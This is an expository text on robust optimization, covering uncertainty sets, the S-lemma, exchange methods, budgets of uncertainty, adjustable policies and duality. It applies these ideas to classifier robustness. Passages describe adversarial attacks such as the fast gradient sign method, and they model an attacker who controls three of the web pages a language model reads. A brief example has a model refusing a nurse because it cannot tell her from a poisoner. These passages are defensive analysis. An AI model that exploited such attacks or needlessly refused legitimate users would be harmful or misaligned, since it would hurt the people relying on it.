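A problem with a robust constraint can be much easier to solve than one with the chance constraint it replaces. Bertsimas and colleagues tested this on an investor who divides money between cash and ten stock and bond indices, and wants a high expected return with a low probability of losing money. They used 300 past monthly returns as the probability distribution. The exact problem, with the chance constraint, requires yes-or-no variables and is NP-hard. The robust versions instead require that the portfolio not lose money for any returns in an uncertainty set. Enlarging the set generally lowers both the expected return and the probability of a loss.

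The experiments used three shapes of uncertainty set at 200 sizes each, giving 600 robust problems. On a laptop, these took just under 10 minutes in total, or about a second each. Eight exact problems took about 5.2 hours in total, and the slowest took more than two hours.

For two of the three shapes, the robust portfolios were nearly as good as the exact ones, whose probability of a loss was at most 2 to 3 percent lower. The third shape gave more cautious portfolios. Bertsimas and colleagues then multiplied every past return by a random number between 0.98 and 1.02 to imitate errors in the data. With these altered returns, at least one robust method beat the exact solution at every return level tested. They ran only one such trial but describe its results as typical.

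The investor in this experiment could choose a set with a convenient shape, because the set served only to limit the probability of a loss. In a safety requirement, the set is part of what the designer has to guarantee, so they may have to work with an inconvenient shape.

### Linear policies and classifiers

The derivations apply directly to a policy whose output is a linear function of its input. In the aircraft example, with its limit of 15 degrees in either direction, suppose the command is θ₀ + θᵀx, and reading j may differ from its midpoint m_j by up to r_j. The readings now play the part of the uncertain coefficients, and the requirement reduces to

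|θ₀ + θᵀm| + r₁|θ₁| + … + r_n|θ_n| ≤ 15.

This one inequality covers every point in the box and is convex in θ, so a designer can impose it during training and know that it holds exactly.

A linear classifier works in a similar way. It assigns an input x to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, according to the sign of the score θᵀx. The product y·θᵀx, its margin, is positive when the answer is correct. Suppose an adversary may change each feature of the input by at most ε, and the designer wants the margin to stay at or above some level m whatever the adversary does:

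y·θᵀ(x + δ) ≥ m for every δ with |δ_j| ≤ ε for all j.

The change δ adds the sum of the terms yθ_jδ_j to the margin. The adversary can choose each δ_j separately, and the most harmful choice is a change of size ε against the sign of yθ_j, which costs ε|θ_j|. The infinitely many constraints for one training example therefore become

y·θᵀx − ε‖θ‖₁ ≥ m, where ‖θ‖₁ = |θ₁| + … + |θ_n|.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives the corresponding result for other norms, with the dual norm in place of the l1 norm.

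The margin can shrink a lot even if each change is small. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. If every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.25, the worst change lowers the margin by 0.25 × 78.4 = 19.6. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the typical effect on the margin is only about 0.7. Testing with random noise would therefore greatly underestimate the worst case.

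*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an early study of such attacks, introduced the "fast gradient sign method", which moves every feature by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The method finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier but only approximates it for neural networks. The reduction also works for training losses that fall as the margin grows. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), for example, the worst-case logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−y·θᵀx + ε‖θ‖₁)), which can be computed without a search. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) uses the same reduction for a family of norms.

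The l1 norm of a model's weights is often added to the loss as a separate penalty, but here it is inside the loss. Once the margin on an example is large enough, the logistic loss is close to zero and the norm hardly affects it. A separate l1 penalty keeps pushing the weights down however large the margins are, which is why *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes it as "more 'worst case' than adversarial training".

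### Which combinations are tractable

When the constraints are not linear, whether the problem can be solved depends largely on how the shape of the uncertainty set fits the form of the constraint. The table follows the survey by Bertsimas and colleagues. A semidefinite program is a convex problem in which a matrix that depends on the decision must have no negative eigenvalues.

| Nominal problem | Tractable uncertainty sets | NP-hard uncertainty sets |
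|---|---|---|
| Linear | polyhedra, ellipsoids, balls in general norms | none of the usual ones |
| Quadratic or second-order cone | a single ellipsoid | polyhedra, intersections of ellipsoids |
| Semidefinite | a single unknown matrix of bounded norm, without further structure | ellipsoids and polyhedra, in general |
| Discrete, such as finding a shortest path | a range for each cost, with at most Γ costs above their nominal values | two alternative lists of costs |

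Boxes are among the easiest sets for linear constraints but among the hard ones for quadratic constraints. In a linear constraint, each uncertain quantity has its own worst value, regardless of the others. A quadratic constraint may contain a product such as z₁z₂, where the worst value of z₁ depends on the sign of z₂. A convex quadratic still reaches its worst case at a corner of the box, but no known method avoids searching exponentially many corners in the hardest instances.

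For convex problems, a short list of possible scenarios is always manageable, because the designer can write out the constraint for each one. If the constraint is linear in the uncertain data, this also covers every mixture of the scenarios. In discrete problems, even two scenarios can make the problem hard. Finding the route with the shortest worst-case travel time under two sets of traffic conditions is NP-hard, although finding the shortest route under either set alone is easy. If instead each of n costs may rise within its own range, but at most Γ of them (the budget of uncertainty) may rise at once, solving the nominal problem n + 1 times is enough.

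### The S-lemma

A single ellipsoid is tractable for quadratic constraints because of the S-lemma, which the control theorist Vladimir Yakubovich proved in 1971. Suppose h is a quadratic function and the requirement is h(z) ≤ 0 for every z in the unit ball. The lemma implies that this holds exactly when some number τ ≥ 0 satisfies

h(z) ≤ τ(‖z‖₂² − 1) for every z whatsoever.

One direction is easy, since the right-hand side is zero or negative inside the ball. The other direction is surprising because h may not be concave, in which case maximizing it is not a convex problem. The second condition is much easier to check because it requires a quadratic function to be nonnegative everywhere, which is true exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Searching for τ and the decision together is then a semidefinite program.

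As an illustration, let h(z) = 3z² + 2z − 5 for a single number z between −1 and 1. Choosing τ = 4 gives

4(z² − 1) − h(z) = z² − 2z + 1 = (z − 1)²,

which is never negative. The number 4 therefore proves that h(z) ≤ 0 on the whole interval.

Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, show that the S-lemma generally fails when two or more quadratic inequalities describe the set. In one of their examples, the conditions u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 together imply that uv ≥ 1, but no weighted sum of them with non-negative weights proves it, even with obviously true inequalities added. Problems with arbitrarily many quadratic constraints include integer programming, so an efficient general version of the lemma is very unlikely. For special cases, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give new conditions under which the lemma extends to systems of quadratic inequalities.

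### Safe approximations

With several ellipsoids, a designer can look for one multiplier for each. The constraint holds if suitable multipliers exist, but it may or may not hold if none do. This is a safe, or inner, approximation, which replaces an intractable constraint with a tractable one that accepts only decisions satisfying the original, though it may reject some of those.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski measure how cautious such an approximation is by enlarging the uncertainty set around its centre. An approximation is tight within a factor k if it accepts every decision that would remain safe with a set k times as large. They consider second-order cone constraints in which the uncertain data on the left-hand side vary independently of those on the right. Their approximation is exact if the left-hand data lie in a single ellipsoid, and tight within π/2, about 1.57, if they lie in a box. In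 the box case, it therefore accepts every decision that would remain safe if the box were 57 percent wider, however many dimensions the box has. For an intersection of ellipsoids, the factor is at most √(2 ln(6R)), where R is the sum of the ranks of the matrices that define them. This bound grows slowly, from 4.2 when R is a thousand to 5.6 when R is a million. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos had introduced approximations of this kind, each a single semidefinite program, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems* (2002).

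*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies the same idea to kernel classifiers, training them on an upper bound on the worst-case loss. These classifiers compute a nonlinear score from the similarity between an input and the training examples, so the simple formula for linear classifiers does not apply. The upper bound can also be non-convex in the classifier, so the paper uses a limit on the slope of the loss to obtain a convex problem. Earlier methods drew the uncertainty set in the space of transformed features instead of the input space, and were often too conservative according to the paper. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's guarantee on tightness for boxes depends on the quadratic structure, so an upper bound for another kind of model may be far looser.

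### Solving with a growing list of inputs

If no formula or good approximation is available, a designer can start with a short list of inputs and solve the problem for those inputs alone. The designer then searches U for the input on which the solution violates the constraint most, adds it to the list and solves again, repeating until the worst violation is below a chosen tolerance. Blankenship and Falk published a general version of this procedure in *Infinitely constrained optimization problems* (1976). Later authors call it an exchange or cutting-set method.

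Suppose a robot pushes with a force that has two components, p and q, neither of them negative. The push must not exceed 1 newton in any direction, so for every angle α,

p·cos α + q·sin α ≤ 1.

The reward is 2p + q. In this case a formula gives the best reward, √5 ≈ 2.236, because the constraints together mean that the total force √(p² + q²) is at most 1. The exchange method can find nearly the same answer without the formula. Here it starts with two directions on the list, 0° and 90°.

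| Round | Direction added | Reward | Force in the worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.000 | 1.414 N, at 45° |
| 2 | 45° | 2.414 | 1.082 N, at 22.5° |
| 3 | 22.5° | 2.262 | 1.020 N, at 33.75° |
| 4 | 33.75° | 2.246 | 1.005 N, at 28.1° |

After four solutions, the violation is down to half a percent, but all four are still unsafe. This is typical, because a finite list of constraints permits every decision that the full set permits, and usually others. *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (2011) gives a modified method that, under mild assumptions, needs only finitely many steps to find a decision satisfying all the constraints.

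Convex problems allow a simpler repair. In *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, Mutapcic and Boyd (2009) mix the last solution with any decision that satisfies every constraint with some margin. For the robot, that decision can be not pushing at all, and the mixture scales the last push down by half a percent. The repaired push is safe in every direction and earns a reward of 2.235. No safe push can earn more than the unrepaired reward of 2.246, so the designer knows, without knowing the formula, that the repaired push earns at most about 0.011 less than the best safe one.

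Gorissen and colleagues recommend the exchange method when no tractable reformulation exists, and report that it often needs only a few rounds. In one experiment, Mutapcic and Boyd applied it to 40 radio antennas that together should receive signals from one direction and reject those from most others. Each antenna could be out of place by up to 0.03 wavelengths along each axis. The constraint depends on position through sines and cosines, but each antenna's worst error is easy to compute once a single common angle is fixed, and trying 36 angles finds the worst case to within 0.76 percent. The method produced a very good design in 10 rounds and met its tolerance in 20. Mutapcic and Boyd report that, in general, the solving steps together take three or four times as much computation as the nominal problem when each round starts from the previous solution. Searching for the worst case takes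 additional computation.

### When the exchange method converges

Blankenship and Falk proved convergence for continuous objectives and constraints when the decisions and the inputs both come from compact sets, which are bounded and include their boundaries. In *Semi-Infinite Programming*, López and Still proved a similar theorem that requires the starting list to leave only a compact set of possible decisions. The solver must return the best decision for the current list, and the search must return the worst input in all of U.

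An example from López and Still shows why the starting list matters. The task is to minimise θ₁ subject to θ₁ + tθ₂ ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to 1. The constraint at t = 0 gives θ₁ ≥ 0, so the minimum is zero. With any finite grid that omits t = 0, however fine, θ₁ can fall without limit as θ₂ grows.

Mutapcic and Boyd also bound the number of rounds. Suppose the constraint functions change by at most L per unit of distance between decisions. If one round's solution violates a constraint by more than the tolerance s, every later solution has to satisfy that constraint, so it must lie at least s/L away. Only finitely many points that far apart fit into a ball of radius R containing all the possible decisions. With n decision variables, the number of rounds is at most

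(2RL/s + 1)ⁿ.

The published bound has RL/s in place of 2RL/s, because the proof uses the diameter of the balls around the solutions as if it were their radius. In the robot example, with s = 0.005, the corrected bound is about 80,000 rounds, although four were enough. Mutapcic and Boyd note that the method usually needs far fewer rounds than the bound allows. For a model with millions of weights, the bound proves only that the method would eventually stop.

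Designs and training runs can both generate very long lists of constraints. *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation* (2021) notes that reformulation and exchange methods can both produce excessively large problems. It describes alternatives that adjust the decision and the worst-case data together over many steps that each take little computation, and cites one that reaches accuracy ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². These guarantees also rely on suitable convex structure.

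The exchange method depends most on its search for the worst input. Mutapcic and Boyd list several cases in which this search is exact, including short lists of inputs, linear functions on ellipsoids or polyhedra, and functions on a box that always rise or always fall with each input. For other functions they suggest approximate searches, such as climbing from many random starting points or moving each input to its upper or lower limit according to the sign of the derivative, which is the same rule as the fast gradient sign method. An approximate search can miss the worst input and underestimate the violation, so the method may stop too early. They acknowledge that a designer with only an approximate search cannot even be sure whether a given decision satisfies the robust constraint.

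### Why neural networks break the assumptions

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski wrote in 2008 that to be tractable, a problem generally must at least be convex and have constraints that are linear in the decision when the data are fixed, and linear in the data when the decision is fixed. Neural networks have neither property.

A network's output is not linear in its input. Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, z), and two such units can produce an absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). A sum of absolute values of different combinations of the inputs is convex, so its worst case on a box lies at a corner, and finding that corner is as difficult as it was for quadratic constraints. Deeper networks can also have local maxima in the interior. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, as training proceeds, the loss of an image classifier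 tends to become convex in the input within the small region an adversary may use. The worst input then lies on the boundary of that region, which helps fast approximate searches. But maximising a convex function remains hard in general, and deciding whether a trained network satisfies a constraint on a whole box is NP-hard for common types of network.

The constraint is not convex in the weights either. Suppose a tiny network has two weights and output θ₁θ₂x, where x is between −1 and 1 and the output must never exceed 1. The weights (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) are both safe, since each pair has a product of 1, but their average, (2.125, 2.125), gives outputs of up to about 4.5. Mixing an unsafe network's weights with a safe one's therefore no longer reliably makes it safe, and training on the current list of inputs may settle on a solution far from the best.

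Developers nevertheless use a rough version of the exchange method. In adversarial training, they alter inputs to make the current network perform as badly as possible, then train it on those inputs. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) formulates this as a robust optimization problem. The search is approximate, the training between searches is incomplete, and developers usually discard old inputs, a step Blankenship and Falk could justify only for convex problems. Such a search can prove that a network violates a constraint by finding an input that breaks it, but proving that the network satisfies the constraint requires an upper bound on the worst case, which failed searches cannot provide.

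## How much performance does robustness cost?

Requiring a constraint to hold on every member of an uncertainty set rules out some decisions that would do well on most of the set. Researchers call the resulting loss in the objective the price of robustness. In the speed example, the best speed for the average road is 6.67 and the robust speed is 5, a loss of 25 percent. The loss depends on how many things the set allows to go wrong at once and on how much the decision maker can observe before acting.

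### Every coefficient at its worst

Take a linear constraint a₁θ₁ + … + a_nθ_n ≤ b in which each coefficient a_j may differ from its nominal value ā_j by up to â_j in either direction. The most that coefficient j can add to the left-hand side is w_j = â_j|θ_j|. Soyster's model amounts to reserving room for all of these additions at once:

āᵀθ + w₁ + … + w_n ≤ b.

For the two motors on a 10-amp circuit, this cut the highest safe load from 5 to 3.70. The reserve looks more excessive as the number of coefficients, n, grows. Suppose there are 200 coefficients, and each independently adds or subtracts w with equal probability. Most of these deviations cancel, so their total is typically around √200·w, or 14w. Soyster's model reserves 200w, a total with a probability of less than one in 10⁶⁰. *Robust Multistage Decision Making* (Delage and Iancu, 2015) gives this conservatism as the reason few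 researchers took up the model before the late 1990s.

### A budget of uncertainty

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a less extreme set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The designer chooses a number Γ, the budget of uncertainty, and the constraint has to hold whenever at most Γ of the coefficients deviate. In the worst case, the coefficients with the largest w_j deviate, so the constraint becomes

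āᵀθ + (the sum of the Γ largest w_j) ≤ b.

Setting Γ = 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting Γ = n gives Soyster's. With Γ = 1, the reserve has to cover only the motor with the larger error, so the highest safe load is 10/2.4 = 4.17.

Which w_j are largest depends on the decision, so a designer might seem to need a separate inequality for every choice of Γ coefficients. For 37 coefficients out of 200, that would be more than 10⁴⁰ inequalities. Duality removes the problem, as it did for polyhedra. The sum of the Γ largest w_j is the maximum of w₁s₁ + … + w_ns_n over numbers s_j between 0 and 1 that add up to at most Γ. This is a linear program, and its dual is

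minimise Γz + p₁ + … + p_n, subject to z + p_j ≥ w_j, z ≥ 0 and p_j ≥ 0 for every j.

The designer can again drop the inner minimisation and let the solver choose z and the p_j together with θ. A linear program therefore stays linear but gains n + 1 variables for each uncertain constraint.

The budget set remains one of the most popular in practice, according to *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026). For example, *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026) uses it to set shop prices that keep the profit margin above a floor, without assuming worst-case demand for every product at once.

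### The chance of a violation

A decision that satisfies the budgeted constraint can fail when more than Γ coefficients deviate. Bertsimas and Sim showed that this is unlikely if the deviations are independent of one another and symmetric, meaning that a deviation of a given size is as likely upwards as downwards. The probability of a violation is then at most

exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

To see why, write the deviation of coefficient j as η_j times its maximum, with η_j between −1 and 1. Let S contain the Γ coefficients with the largest w_j, and let m be the smallest w_j in S. The decision has reserved the sum of w_j over S, so a violation requires

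Σ η_jw_j > Σ_S w_j,

where the first sum runs over all the coefficients. (Symmetry allows the signs of the θ_j to be ignored.) Moving the terms for S to the right-hand side gives

Σ_{not S} η_jw_j > Σ_S (1 − η_j)w_j ≥ m·Σ_S (1 − η_j),

because 1 − η_j is never negative and every w_j in S is at least m. Dividing by m and rearranging gives

Σ_S η_j + Σ_{not S} (w_j/m)η_j > Γ.

A violation therefore requires a weighted sum of n independent deviations, with no weight above 1, to exceed Γ. (If m is zero, no coefficient outside S has any effect and a violation is impossible.)

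The rest is a standard argument about sums of independent quantities. For any t > 0, the probability that the sum exceeds Γ is at most e^(−tΓ) times the expected value of e^(t·sum). Because the quantities are independent, that expected value is a product of n factors. By symmetry, each factor is at most (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2, which is at most e^(t²/2). The probability is therefore at most exp(nt²/2 − tΓ), and choosing t = Γ/n gives the bound.

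To keep the probability of violation at or below ε, the designer needs a budget of Γ = √(2n·ln(1/ε)). At ε = 1 percent this is about 3.03√n, which is 43 of 200 coefficients, or 303 of 10,000. The share falls from 21 to 3 percent because the budget grows only with the square root of n. The ellipsoids of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski have a similar guarantee. Bertsimas and colleagues explain in their survey that an ellipsoid of radius Ω limits the probability of violation to exp(−Ω²/2) when the deviations are independent, bounded and zero on average.

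### Experiments with the budget

Bertsimas and Sim tested their method on a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable collection of items within a weight limit. Each of the 200 items could weigh up to 10 percent more or less than its nominal weight. Ignoring the uncertainty gave a collection worth 5,592. Full protection reduced the value to 5,283, a loss of 5.5 percent. With the budget Γ at about 37, the loss was 1.54 percent, a little over a quarter of the loss under full protection, and the chance of exceeding the weight limit was at most 0.57 percent.

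The 0.57 percent figure comes from a tighter bound in the same paper. The exponential formula gives 3.3 percent at this budget. The tighter bound adds up the probabilities of outcomes of n coin tosses, since the worst symmetric deviations always take one of their two extreme values.

The saving from partial protection disappears when a constraint has few uncertain coefficients. With five, the probability that all of them take their worst values at once can be 1 in 32, or 3.1 percent, so only full protection can guarantee a violation probability of at most 1 percent.

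Bertsimas and Sim met the same difficulty in PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables that Ben-Tal and colleagues had used to show how badly small errors can damage a nominal solution. Protecting against such errors worsened the objective by about 7 percent at almost any budget, unless the designer accepted a high probability of violation. They attributed this to each constraint having few uncertain coefficients.

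The budget set also gave the most cautious portfolios in the investment experiment described earlier. Their caution kept their results nearly unchanged when Bertsimas and colleagues altered every past return by up to 5 percent. The same changes severely distorted the results of the other methods, including the exact one.

### Budgets that depend on the decision

Poss (2013), in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, argues that when a solution uses only a few uncertain coefficients, even if the problem has many, the original budget is too conservative and its probability bound can become meaningless.

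Suppose a driver chooses a route through a network of 10,000 roads, each of which may be delayed, and wants a travel time that the route has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding. The formula with n = 10,000 gives a budget of 245 delayed roads. If the best route uses only 50 roads, this budget allows delays on all of them, as in Soyster's model. Since delays on the other 9,950 roads do not affect the driver, the formula can use n = 50 instead, which gives a budget of 17 with the same guarantee.

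Poss therefore lets the budget depend on the number of components the solution uses. If the budget is an affine function of the decision (a constant plus a weighted sum), solving n + 1 nominal problems is enough, as with a fixed budget. In an earlier test on the knapsack problem, the change reduced the price of robustness by 18 percent on average. On two network problems with hundreds of variables, it reduced the cost of the solution by amounts ranging from less than 1 percent to 40 percent.

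Choosing the uncertainty set from data is also difficult. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that after more than 20 years of research, it is still largely unknown how to derive the set's maximum deviations and budget from observations in a principled way.

### What independence is worth

The bound can fail badly when the deviations are not independent, because the proof used independence to turn one expected value into a product. Consider again 200 deviations of equal size w, with a reserve of 37w. Suppose a single cause, such as a miscalibrated scale, shifts all 200 together by a fraction of w that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The reserve is too small whenever that fraction exceeds 37/200, which happens 41 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.57 percent when the deviations are independent.

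*A Utility Theory Based Interactive Approach to Robustness in Linear Optimization* (2013) models each uncertain quantity as a combination of independent sources of uncertainty and notes that in practice these sources are few compared with the size of the problem. The n in the bound should then be the number of sources. If five sources each shift 40 of the 200 coefficients, n is 5, and a guarantee of 1 percent requires full protection, as in the case of five coefficients.

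A slightly weaker assumption requires a much larger reserve. Suppose the designer knows that the 200 deviations are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of w, but not that they are independent. The survey by Bertsimas and colleagues gives a bound that uses only the means and covariances. With a reserve of Δ standard deviations of the total, the probability of a violation is at most 1/(1 + Δ²). Lowering this bound to 1 percent takes Δ = 9.95, or a reserve of 141w, compared with 43w if the deviations were known to be independent and symmetric.

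Uncertainties can't offset each other in a constraint that contains only one. The lecture *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* considers a construction project in which each job must finish before the next can start, and each scheduling constraint contains the uncertain duration of only one job. If that duration is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 20 days, meeting the constraint with 99 percent probability means allowing 19.9 days, barely less than the 20 days needed to guarantee it.

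The guarantee fails against an adversary who can choose all 200 deviations, because the adversary will push every one in the harmful direction. Only the full reserve of 200w is then enough.

### Budgets for the inputs of AI systems

The margin of the linear image classifier from the previous section could fall by 19.6 if all 784 pixels changed in the worst way. For 99 percent protection against independent noise, a designer needs a budget of only 85 pixels and a margin of 2.1. This smaller margin is justified if the only threat is electronic noise in the camera. But an attacker who knows the weights can defeat the classifier by altering 86 pixels. Fog or a dirty lens may also defeat it, because they change most of the pixels together.

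For an aircraft controller with six instrument readings, a budget helps little even if the instruments fail independently, because all six readings can be at their worst at once with a probability of 1 in 64, which is more than 1 percent.

Budgets are even harder to justify when a system is used repeatedly. A 0.57 percent chance of failure may be acceptable for packing one knapsack, but it allows about 5,700 failures in a million requests.

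A budget can also describe what an attacker can do, and then it needs no assumption about probability. Suppose a language model answers questions after reading 20 web pages, and its developer has good reason to believe that an attacker controls at most three of them. A policy that behaves acceptably whichever three pages the attacker controls, and whatever they contain, is safe against every such attack. The same reasoning applies to a robot designed to tolerate the failure of any two sensors. Such a budget is only as reliable as the reason for its limit. In the web example, the budget limits only the number of pages, so the requirement still covers every possible text on those three.

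The probability bound transfers poorly to text because it relies on the total effect being a sum of small separate effects, so that a few deviations can do only limited damage. But adding or removing the word "not" in a prompt can reverse its meaning. There is also no nominal prompt from which the words deviate independently, because people choose their words together to express one intention.

### Decisions that respond to what they observe

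Shrinking the uncertainty set reduces the performance lost to robustness, but it also reduces protection. Letting the decision depend on the circumstances can reduce that loss while keeping the same protection. For example, the road sensor raised the vehicle's average safe speed from 5 to 6.93.

*Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* (Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues, 2004) introduced the general form of this idea, the adjustable robust counterpart, which combines decisions fixed in advance with wait-and-see decisions. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* assigns each decision an "information base", the part of the data that it may depend on. A decision is fixed in advance if its information base is empty, and can depend on all the data if its information base is complete.

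The difference in cost can be unlimited. In an example from that lecture, a planner must choose the smallest x₁ that satisfies

x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1 and x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂

for every ζ between 0 and ρ, where ρ is below 1. If both variables are fixed in advance, the first constraint is tightest at ζ = ρ and the second at ζ = 0. Together they require x₁ ≥ 2/(1 − ρ), which is 20 when ρ = 0.9 and 200 when ρ = 0.99. If x₂ may depend on ζ, an x₁ of 4 is enough for every ρ, and the smallest possible value is never above 2.42. The fixed plan is expensive because it guards against two values of ζ that cannot occur together.

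Delage and Iancu warn that a carelessly written robust model can lose performance unnecessarily. In one example, a shop orders stock at 0.5 per unit, then pays 1 for each unit left over or short. Demand may be anything from 0 to 2. Ordering one unit costs at most 1.5. But a standard way of writing the problem as a linear program adds variables for the surplus and the shortage, and a direct robust version fixes both before demand is known. The model therefore counts the worst surplus and the worst shortage together, and its solution is to order nothing, at a worst-case cost of 2. Delage and Iancu note that this mistake could lead a practitioner to conclude that robust solutions are necessarily too conservative.

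### What a policy that sees its input still pays for

Suppose a policy's response can depend on the whole input in any way. The robust problem then splits into a separate problem for each input, in which the policy picks the highest-reward response that satisfies the constraint. The constraint may still lower the reward by ruling out a better response. But adding a dangerous input to the uncertainty set changes only the response to that input.

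If one road in a thousand is sheet ice with u = 20, the highest safe fixed speed falls from 5 to 0.5. A controller that detects the ice slows down only there, so its average speed falls from 6.931 to 6.925.

Protecting one input therefore lowers such a policy's performance on others only if the policy cannot tell them apart, or can tell them apart but cannot treat them differently enough. The speed example illustrates both cases. The table gives the best average speed at which the vehicle never overshoots, again for roads with u between 1 and 2.

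| What the controller can do | Average speed |
|---|---|
| Drive at one fixed speed | 5.00 |
| Choose between two preset speeds | 5.86 |
| Choose among four preset speeds | 6.36 |
| Use a sensor with an error of up to 0.1 | 6.48 |
| Follow a straight-line rule in u | 6.67 |
| Follow any rule in u | 6.93 |

With the inaccurate sensor, the controller has to add 0.1 to every reading, up to the maximum of 2, in case the road is wetter than it appears. The figure of 6.48 is for readings that happen to be correct, so the whole loss comes from the possibility of error. Delage and Iancu model such a sensor by pairing each true value in the uncertainty set with the readings the sensor could give for it.

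Language models face a similar limit when a nurse and a poisoner ask about a lethal dose in the same words. The model receives the same input from both, so it has to treat them alike, and a strict rule leads it to refuse the nurse too. An image classifier under attack has no access to the original picture, which may explain some of the accuracy that robust classifiers lose.

A straight-line rule uses the exact value of u, but can only vary the speed linearly with it. The best such rule is v = 13.33 − 4.44u, which meets the safe limit at u = 1.5 and stays below it everywhere else. On the wettest road it gives a speed of 4.44, slower than the safe fixed speed.

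Research on decision rules largely supports this account. *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization* (2017) studies preparing K complete plans in advance and choosing among them once the uncertain data are known. In a shortest-path problem, two plans gave results about 8.3 percent better than one, while ten were only about 0.1 percent better than eight. A few plans provided most of the benefit, as the preset speeds do.

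Other problems need much more flexibility. For two-stage problems with m uncertain demands, *Beyond Worst-case* (2017) reports that a fixed plan can cost on the order of m times as much as the best adjustable plan, and that a moderate number of fixed plans may not help much. Affine rules, the equivalent of the straight line, do better. *A Tractable Approach for designing Piecewise Affine Policies in Two-stage Adjustable Robust Optimization* (2018) reports that they can still cost on the order of √m times as much as the best adjustable plan, but *Beyond Worst-case* reports that they are close to optimal in a broad range of experiments.

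In some problems, adjusting the plan after the uncertain values are known has limited benefit. Bertsimas and colleagues cite a result for a class of two-stage problems with uncertain right-hand sides: if the uncertainty is symmetric, a fixed robust plan costs at most twice as much as a fully adjustable one.

The gain also depends on whether the worst conditions can occur together. Suppose two vehicles drive on separate roads, with conditions u₁ and u₂ between 1 and 2, and a planner wants to guarantee the highest total speed. If both roads can be at their wettest together, the guarantee is 10, with or without sensors. If u₁ + u₂ never exceeds 3, fixed speeds still guarantee only 10, because either road could be at its wettest. Sensors raise the guarantee to 13.33, since the worst case is then when both conditions are 1.5. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization*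 (2023) proves tight bounds on such effects.

These comparisons of guarantees leave out performance outside the worst case. With one vehicle, the highest guaranteed speed is 5 with or without a sensor, and a controller that always drives at 5 has the same guarantee as one that speeds up on dry roads. *An Adaptive Three-Stage Algorithm For Solving Adjustable Min-Max-Regret Problems* (2024) points out that a rule chosen for its worst-case result can perform very badly in other cases. A designer who wants good performance on ordinary inputs should therefore require the constraint to hold in the worst case but maximize the average reward, as in the formal statement at the start.

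Finding the best adjustable rule is usually intractable. Even dividing the uncertainty set optimally into two parts, with one fixed response for each, is NP-hard in general. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* calls the full adjustable problem "more often than not … wishful thinking rather than an actual tool", and recommends choosing a family of rules with finitely many parameters and optimising within it. A neural network is a very flexible family of this kind, which reduces the loss from treating different inputs alike, but training may not find the best rule in the family. When a robustly trained network performs worse than an ordinary one, part of the gap may therefore come from imperfect training instead of the robustness requirement itself.

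## What do Lagrange multipliers reveal about the tradeoff?

Lagrange multipliers show how much each constraint contributes, at the margin, to the reward lost to robustness. Each multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as its constraint loosens. When every input has its own constraint, the multipliers show on which inputs a safety requirement lowers the reward most. They come from a second optimization problem, the dual, which also gives an upper bound on the reward any safe policy can earn.

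### The dual problem

Suppose a designer maximises a reward r(θ) subject to a single constraint G(θ) ≤ 0. The Lagrangian combines the two:

L(θ, λ) = r(θ) − λ·G(θ), with λ ≥ 0.

The dual function d(λ) is the largest value of L(θ, λ) over all decisions θ, safe or unsafe. If θ is safe, G(θ) is zero or negative, so L(θ, λ) is at least r(θ). So d(λ) is at least as large as the reward of every safe decision. This is called weak duality, and it does not require convexity.

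Every λ therefore gives a ceiling on safe rewards, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest ceiling. If P* is the best safe reward and D* is the lowest ceiling, the duality gap is D* − P*. "Strong duality" means the gap is zero.

For a fixed θ, the Lagrangian L is a straight line in λ. The dual function d(λ) is the maximum of these lines over θ, so it is convex, and the dual problem is convex even when the original problem is not. The hard part is computing that maximum. If θ is the weights of a neural network and training stops at a local maximum, the result may be less than d(λ), so it is no longer a reliable upper bound on the original problem's optimal value.

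In convex problems, strong duality holds under the Slater condition, which requires some decision to satisfy every constraint with room to spare. The amount of room also limits the multiplier. If a decision earns r′ and satisfies the constraint with margin ξ, then

P* = d(λ*) ≥ r′ + λ*·ξ, so λ* ≤ (P* − r′)/ξ.

In the speed example, driving at v = 4 leaves a margin of 2 metres on the wettest road and gives up 1 unit of speed, so the multiplier is at most 1/2. When every safe decision has only a tiny margin, the multiplier can be very large.

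### One weight for each input

If every input has its own constraint, λ becomes a weighting μ over the uncertainty set. For road conditions u between 1 and 2, the Lagrangian is

L(v, μ) = v − Σ μ(u)·(u·v − 10) = v·(1 − Σ μ(u)·u) + 10·Σ μ(u),

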